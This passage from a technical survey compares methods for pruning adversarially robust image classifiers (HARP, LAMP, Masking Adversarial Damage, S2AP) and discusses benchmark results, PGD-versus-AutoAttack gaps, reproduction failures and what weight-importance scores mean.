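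Their own method, HARP, learns how much of each layer to keep as well as which weights. It adds a penalty to the loss on attacked images:

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\max\left(\frac{n}{aN}-1,\;0\right)$$

where N is the number of weights in the unpruned network, n is the number currently in use, a is the share to keep, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a network with a million weights must keep 10% of them and still uses 150,000, the penalty is 0.5λ. Once it uses 100,000 or fewer, the penalty is zero. The formula does not specify which layers the weights should come from, but HARP never reduces a layer below a tenth of the overall target. It raises λ in steps, so robustness comes first and the required size later.

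Zhao and Wressnegger then tested each half of the method alone. For a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, learning only the scores gave 43.7% accuracy under PGD, learning only the layers' shares gave 46.6%, and learning both gave 50.4%. At this sparsity, how many weights to prune from each layer therefore mattered more than which ones. The order reversed at 99.9% sparsity, where learning only the scores gave 35.9% and learning only the shares gave 27.5%.

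Older methods also improved when some layers were pruned more than others. An existing rule, LAMP, scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 1, 0.31 and 0.07. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so no layer is removed entirely. When Zhao and Wressnegger used LAMP to set how much to prune from each layer at 99% sparsity, RADMM rose from 42.3% to 48.3% and HYDRA from 45.8% to 50.1%, almost level with HARP. Most of HARP's advantage at that sparsity evidently came from how it divided the pruning among layers. But on ImageNet, LAMP made HYDRA worse, so no single formula for dividing the pruning suits every network.

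HARP pruned a ResNet-18 to 99% sparsity without reducing its robustness when the network was trained with plain adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.3% before pruning and 45.6% after, though clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.1%. With TRADES training, accuracy under AutoAttack started higher but fell four points, from 49.5% to 45.5%.

### Second-order saliency

Another approach estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were gone. At the bottom of a valley in the loss, the slope is zero, so the effect of a change depends on the curvature. Setting weight w to zero then raises the loss by about

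$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 H$$

where H is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. To prune for robustness, one uses the curvature of the loss on attacked images. Here are four weights, two of which must go:

| Weight | Curvature of the adversarial loss | Estimated rise in loss if removed | Magnitude pruning | Saliency pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.064 | Keep | Remove |
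| −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.180 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.018 | Remove | Remove |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.200 | Remove | Keep |

Saliency pruning keeps the smallest weight, 0.1, because removing it would raise the adversarial loss most. It removes the largest weight, 0.8, because the loss hardly depends on it. If the weights don't interact, magnitude pruning raises the loss by 0.218 and saliency pruning by 0.082.

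Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, extend this idea in two ways. They include some of the interactions between weights, and they deal with the fact that even a robust network isn't at the bottom of the valley for attacked images, many of which it still gets wrong. For each attacked training image, they search for a mask with values between 0 and 1 that makes the network classify that image correctly. They then calculate

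$$\Delta L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\theta\odot(1-m)\big]^{\top} H\,\big[\theta\odot(1-m)\big]$$

where m is the mask and H is now a table of curvatures for all pairs of weights, which they approximate. The masks fit single attacked images too closely to be useful for others, so they average the results over the training set and delete the weights with the lowest averages.

The ResNet-18 had 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 90% of its weights were pruned, compared with 49.4% before pruning. HYDRA, another pruning method, reached 47.6% in the same setup. The most salient weights were in the first layers, which fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that robustness depends heavily on early layers.

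### S2AP

When learned scores decide which weights to prune, a tiny change in a score near the cut-off can cause a large change in the loss. Suppose four weights have scores of 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and only the two with the highest scores are kept. If the third score rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the second weight is removed from the network and the third comes back at full strength.

In S2AP, Piras and colleagues apply the idea of adversarial weight perturbation to the scores:

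$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta\odot M(s+z)\big)$$

where z is a change to the scores and γ again limits its size in each layer. The steps for each batch are the same as before, with scores in place of weights. S2AP can be added to any method that learns scores. On a ResNet-18, it lengthened the mask search from 3.3 to 4.0 hours.

With S2AP, the mask usually differed from the first mask in fewer entries during the search. This doesn't by itself mean the mask was better, because the scores start in proportion to the weights, so a mask close to the first one is also fairly close to what magnitude pruning would choose.

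Adding S2AP to HARP raised the accuracy of a 90%-sparse ResNet-18 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 49.47% to 50.34%. S2AP improved robustness in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, by at most 1.3 points. The results on SVHN were less consistent, with several large gains but also drops of 3.7 and 5.1 points.

The mask may account for little of S2AP's gain, because S2AP also adds adversarial weight perturbation to the fine-tuning, which raises the robustness of unpruned networks too. Before any fine-tuning, the two HARP masks scored 49.42% and 49.60%, a smaller difference than the roughly 0.7 points by which each score varied between runs. A fairer test would fine-tune both masks with adversarial weight perturbation.

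At higher sparsity, the masks could score very differently before fine-tuning. For HARP on a VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP's mask scored 36.4% before fine-tuning and the original mask scored 24.2%. After fine-tuning, they scored 42.0% and 41.4%, so the lead shrank from 12.2 points to 0.6.

Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. HARP's layer-wise shares don't carry over easily to this design, so they used HYDRA:

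| Sparsity | HYDRA, clean / AutoAttack | HYDRA with S2AP, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.9% / 26.5% | 64.5% / 27.9% |
| 40% | 63.9% / 25.3% | 64.1% / 26.3% |
| 50% | 63.0% / 24.7% | 63.9% / 25.9% |

S2AP added 1.1 to 1.4 points of robustness. The S2AP paper describes its experiment as the first adversarial pruning of a transformer, although *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, discussed below, had already included MobileViT, which combines attention with convolution. The sparsities are low compared with the 90% or more usual for convolutional networks. The transformer was also much less robust than the ResNet-18 even with only a fifth of its weights removed, so these results don't show whether heavy pruning would work on a robust transformer.

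The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. The S2AP paper took its unpruned network from Zhao and Wressnegger, and both papers report a clean accuracy of 60.25% for it. However, the S2AP paper reports a robust accuracy of 36.8%, while Zhao and Wressnegger measured 28.8% under AutoAttack.

### A common benchmark

Most papers on adversarial pruning compare a new method with two or three others, each with its own choice of networks, sparsities and attacks. Only 9 of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed were tested with AutoAttack in their original papers, and three others relied on PGD with fewer than ten steps.

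The benchmark puts the methods on an equal footing at the testing stage. Piras and colleagues obtained working code for 11 of them, pruned 168 networks, and ran AutoAttack on the full test set at 8/255. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with single weights removed:

| Method | Before pruning, clean / AutoAttack | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | Not applicable | 80.7% / 46.5% | 75.4% / 42.0% |
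| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| RADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 80.5% / 43.7% | 71.2% / 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | 72.2% / 38.8% |
| Masking Adversarial Damage | 80.3% / 43.5% | 73.7% / 41.1% | 58.9% / 29.3% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | Not reported | Not reported / 42.2% | Not reported / 37.0% |
| Magnitude pruning, same share of each layer | Not reported | Not reported / 39.7% | Not reported / 30.0% |

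Flying Bird and HARP did best overall, and they were the only methods to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity on both networks tested. Piras and colleagues attribute this to both methods adjusting the sparsity of each layer. Flying Bird's result is notable because it chooses weights only by their size and gradient, without learned scores.

The methods rank differently by how much robustness each one lost. At 90% sparsity, RADMM lost 0.7 points, Masking Adversarial Damage 2.4, HYDRA 3.6 and HARP 4.1. HARP still ended up more robust than the other three because it started from a more robust network.

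Pruning may have caused little of even HARP's drop in robustness. Its unpruned network has the same accuracies, 81.30% and 49.48%, as the network Zhao and Wressnegger trained with TRADES. Their network from plain adversarial training had 82.9% and 45.3%, close to the 83.4% and 45.4% of the pruned network in the benchmark. If the pruning and fine-tuning used the plain adversarial loss, the switch from TRADES could explain the whole drop, and removing 90% of the weights would not have reduced robustness.

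The S2AP experiments fit this explanation. Piras and colleagues used TRADES at every stage, and HARP's robust accuracy was 49.4% before pruning and 49.5% at 90% sparsity. The two sets of HARP results differ by four points because the networks were trained differently. That gap is several times the gain from S2AP, so S2AP's 50.3% can't be compared with the benchmark's 45.4%.

Magnitude pruning needs no mask search, and with LAMP it is surprisingly competitive. LAMP added 2.5 points of robustness at 90% sparsity and almost 7 at 99%. At 99%, magnitude pruning with LAMP beat five of the ten more elaborate methods in the benchmark. Few papers had compared their methods with such a simple rule. A new way of scoring weights should have to beat it, preferably when both prune the same share of each layer.

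### Overestimated robustness

When the original papers reported only PGD results, those results were about 2 to 6 points higher than the benchmark's AutoAttack results. For Robust Bird on a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, for example, the original figure was 49.1% and the benchmark's was 43.4%. Part of each difference may come from retraining the networks, and in a few cases the sparsities did not match exactly.

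Unpruned networks also have a gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, almost five points for Zhao and Wressnegger's ResNet-18. This gap is often larger than the difference between pruning methods, so a PGD figure from one paper can't be compared with an AutoAttack figure from another.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead. Piras and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. For example, if a network gets one of five images wrong from the start, and the other four need changes of 2, 5, 9 and 12 on the 255-point pixel scale, its accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8.

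On CIFAR-10, these curves crossed. HARP was the most robust at small attack budgets, Flying Bird was usually ahead near 8/255, and HYDRA led at large budgets. HARP's early lead is partly due to its higher clean accuracy, since every curve starts at the clean accuracy. Someone who expects attacks weaker or stronger than the usual 8/255 might reasonably choose a different method.

### Failures to reproduce

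The benchmark's CIFAR-10 results for Masking Adversarial Damage were about 5 points below the published ones, which Zhao and Wressnegger also could not fully reproduce. On SVHN, Piras and colleagues often could not get the method to train. They also could not repair or adapt the code for two other methods.

Much of the shortfall for Masking Adversarial Damage was present before pruning. The unpruned ResNet-18 had 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack in the original paper and 43.5% in the benchmark. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in the paper and 2.4 in the benchmark. For VGG-16, the drops were 0.8 and 0.5 points. At that sparsity, the method chose which weights to prune roughly as well as Lee and colleagues reported, and the difference in results comes mainly from adversarial training. At 99% sparsity, the method did much worse than they reported.

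The method with the largest failure, about 15 points, searches for robust subnetworks in a network with random weights and never trains them. In the benchmark, it reached 14.3% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. The same method reached 34.4% in the S2AP experiments.

### Does fine-tuning matter more than the choice of weights?

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, argue that the rule for choosing which weights to remove has little effect on the final network. They pruned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in five ways: at random, by weight size, by two estimates of the effect on the loss, and with LAMP. Clean and robust accuracy fell as they removed more of the network, but the five versions performed similarly after fine-tuning. They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning is mainly responsible for restoring performance.

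S2AP's VGG-16 results support them, since fine-tuning nearly erased a 12-point difference between two masks. But fine-tuning doesn't always do this. Lee and colleagues compared their rule with random pruning and with the reverse rule, which deletes the most salient weights first, and fine-tuned every network. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights removed | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
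|---|---|---|
| Least salient | 81.4% / 45.1% | 61.5% / 35.0% |
| Random | 70.5% / 39.7% | 46.3% / 28.4% |
| Most salient | 69.6% / 38.7% | 53.2% / 30.1% |

The rule scored more than five points higher than random pruning at both sparsities. HYDRA's lead of more than seven points over magnitude pruning under PGD at 99% sparsity also remained after full fine-tuning.

The results may disagree because the method of Bai and colleagues removes whole filters. Each filter contains both useful and useless weights, so the choice of filter may matter little. The comparison by Lee and colleagues also varies both how many weights each layer loses and which ones. Random pruning removes about the same share of every layer, while their rule can remove less from a layer with many salient weights, such as the first. Some of the rule's advantage may therefore come from how it distributes pruning across layers.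 A clean test would have both methods remove the same number of weights from any given layer, so that they differ only in which weights they remove.

Bai and colleagues' own method is consistent with this. It gives each layer a sensitivity score much like RiFT's and prunes the least sensitive layers most. Fine-tuning can apparently make up for a poor choice of what to prune within a layer more easily than for pruning too much of the layer.

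### What do importance scores identify?

A high score means that the network relies on a weight to classify attacked training images, given the other weights. A low score means only that the network can classify them without it, since the weight might duplicate another one or have almost no effect.

Choosing which of a network's millions of weights to keep is itself a way of training it. If pruning makes a network more robust, this shows that the remaining weights work well together, but not that the deleted ones were harmful. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 that had trained only on clean images and had 0% robust accuracy, and searched for the best half of its weights to keep. This raised accuracy under PGD to 43.5% without changing any of the remaining weights. In the S2AP experiments, a ResNet-18 with random weights also contained subnetworks with 34.4% robust accuracy. Those weights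 had learned nothing, so the deleted ones can't have stored mistakes.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) comes closer to targeting a particular fault. Its main aim is to make classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches when the training set contained photographs, by removing weights that respond to differences between the kinds. On two image datasets, a network with 80% of its weights removed was more robust than the full network at almost every attack strength. The attacks included the single-step FGSM. The paper suggests that attacks may also exploit the removed weights, but notes that sensitivity to the kind of image and sensitivity to attack are different quantities.

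Masking Adversarial Damage provides a more direct test of whether some weights are harmful, though Lee and colleagues didn't design it as one. In their formula, a weight that the mask leaves unchanged (m = 1) scores zero, so it is among the first pruned. The high-scoring weights include those that the mask reduced to correct the network's answers on attacked images, so any harmful weights should be among them. Yet at 90% sparsity, pruning the highest-scoring weights first gave 38.7% robust accuracy, while keeping them gave 45.1%. A weight that causes an error on one attacked image may be needed to classify many others correctly, and retraining can adjust it.

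A low score also does not show that a weight has memorised a training image. HYDRA and HARP learn their scores on the training images, where memorising an image lowers the loss. A weight that memorises one should therefore score higher than a useless weight, although probably lower than one that helps with thousands of images. Pruning to 90% sparsity might well remove it, along with many weights that have memorised nothing.

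One could separate these cases by calculating the scores twice, once on attacked training images and once on attacked images that the network has never seen. A weight that matters only for the training images might be involved in memorisation. One could then remove only those weights and run AutoAttack, using random removals from the same layers as a control.
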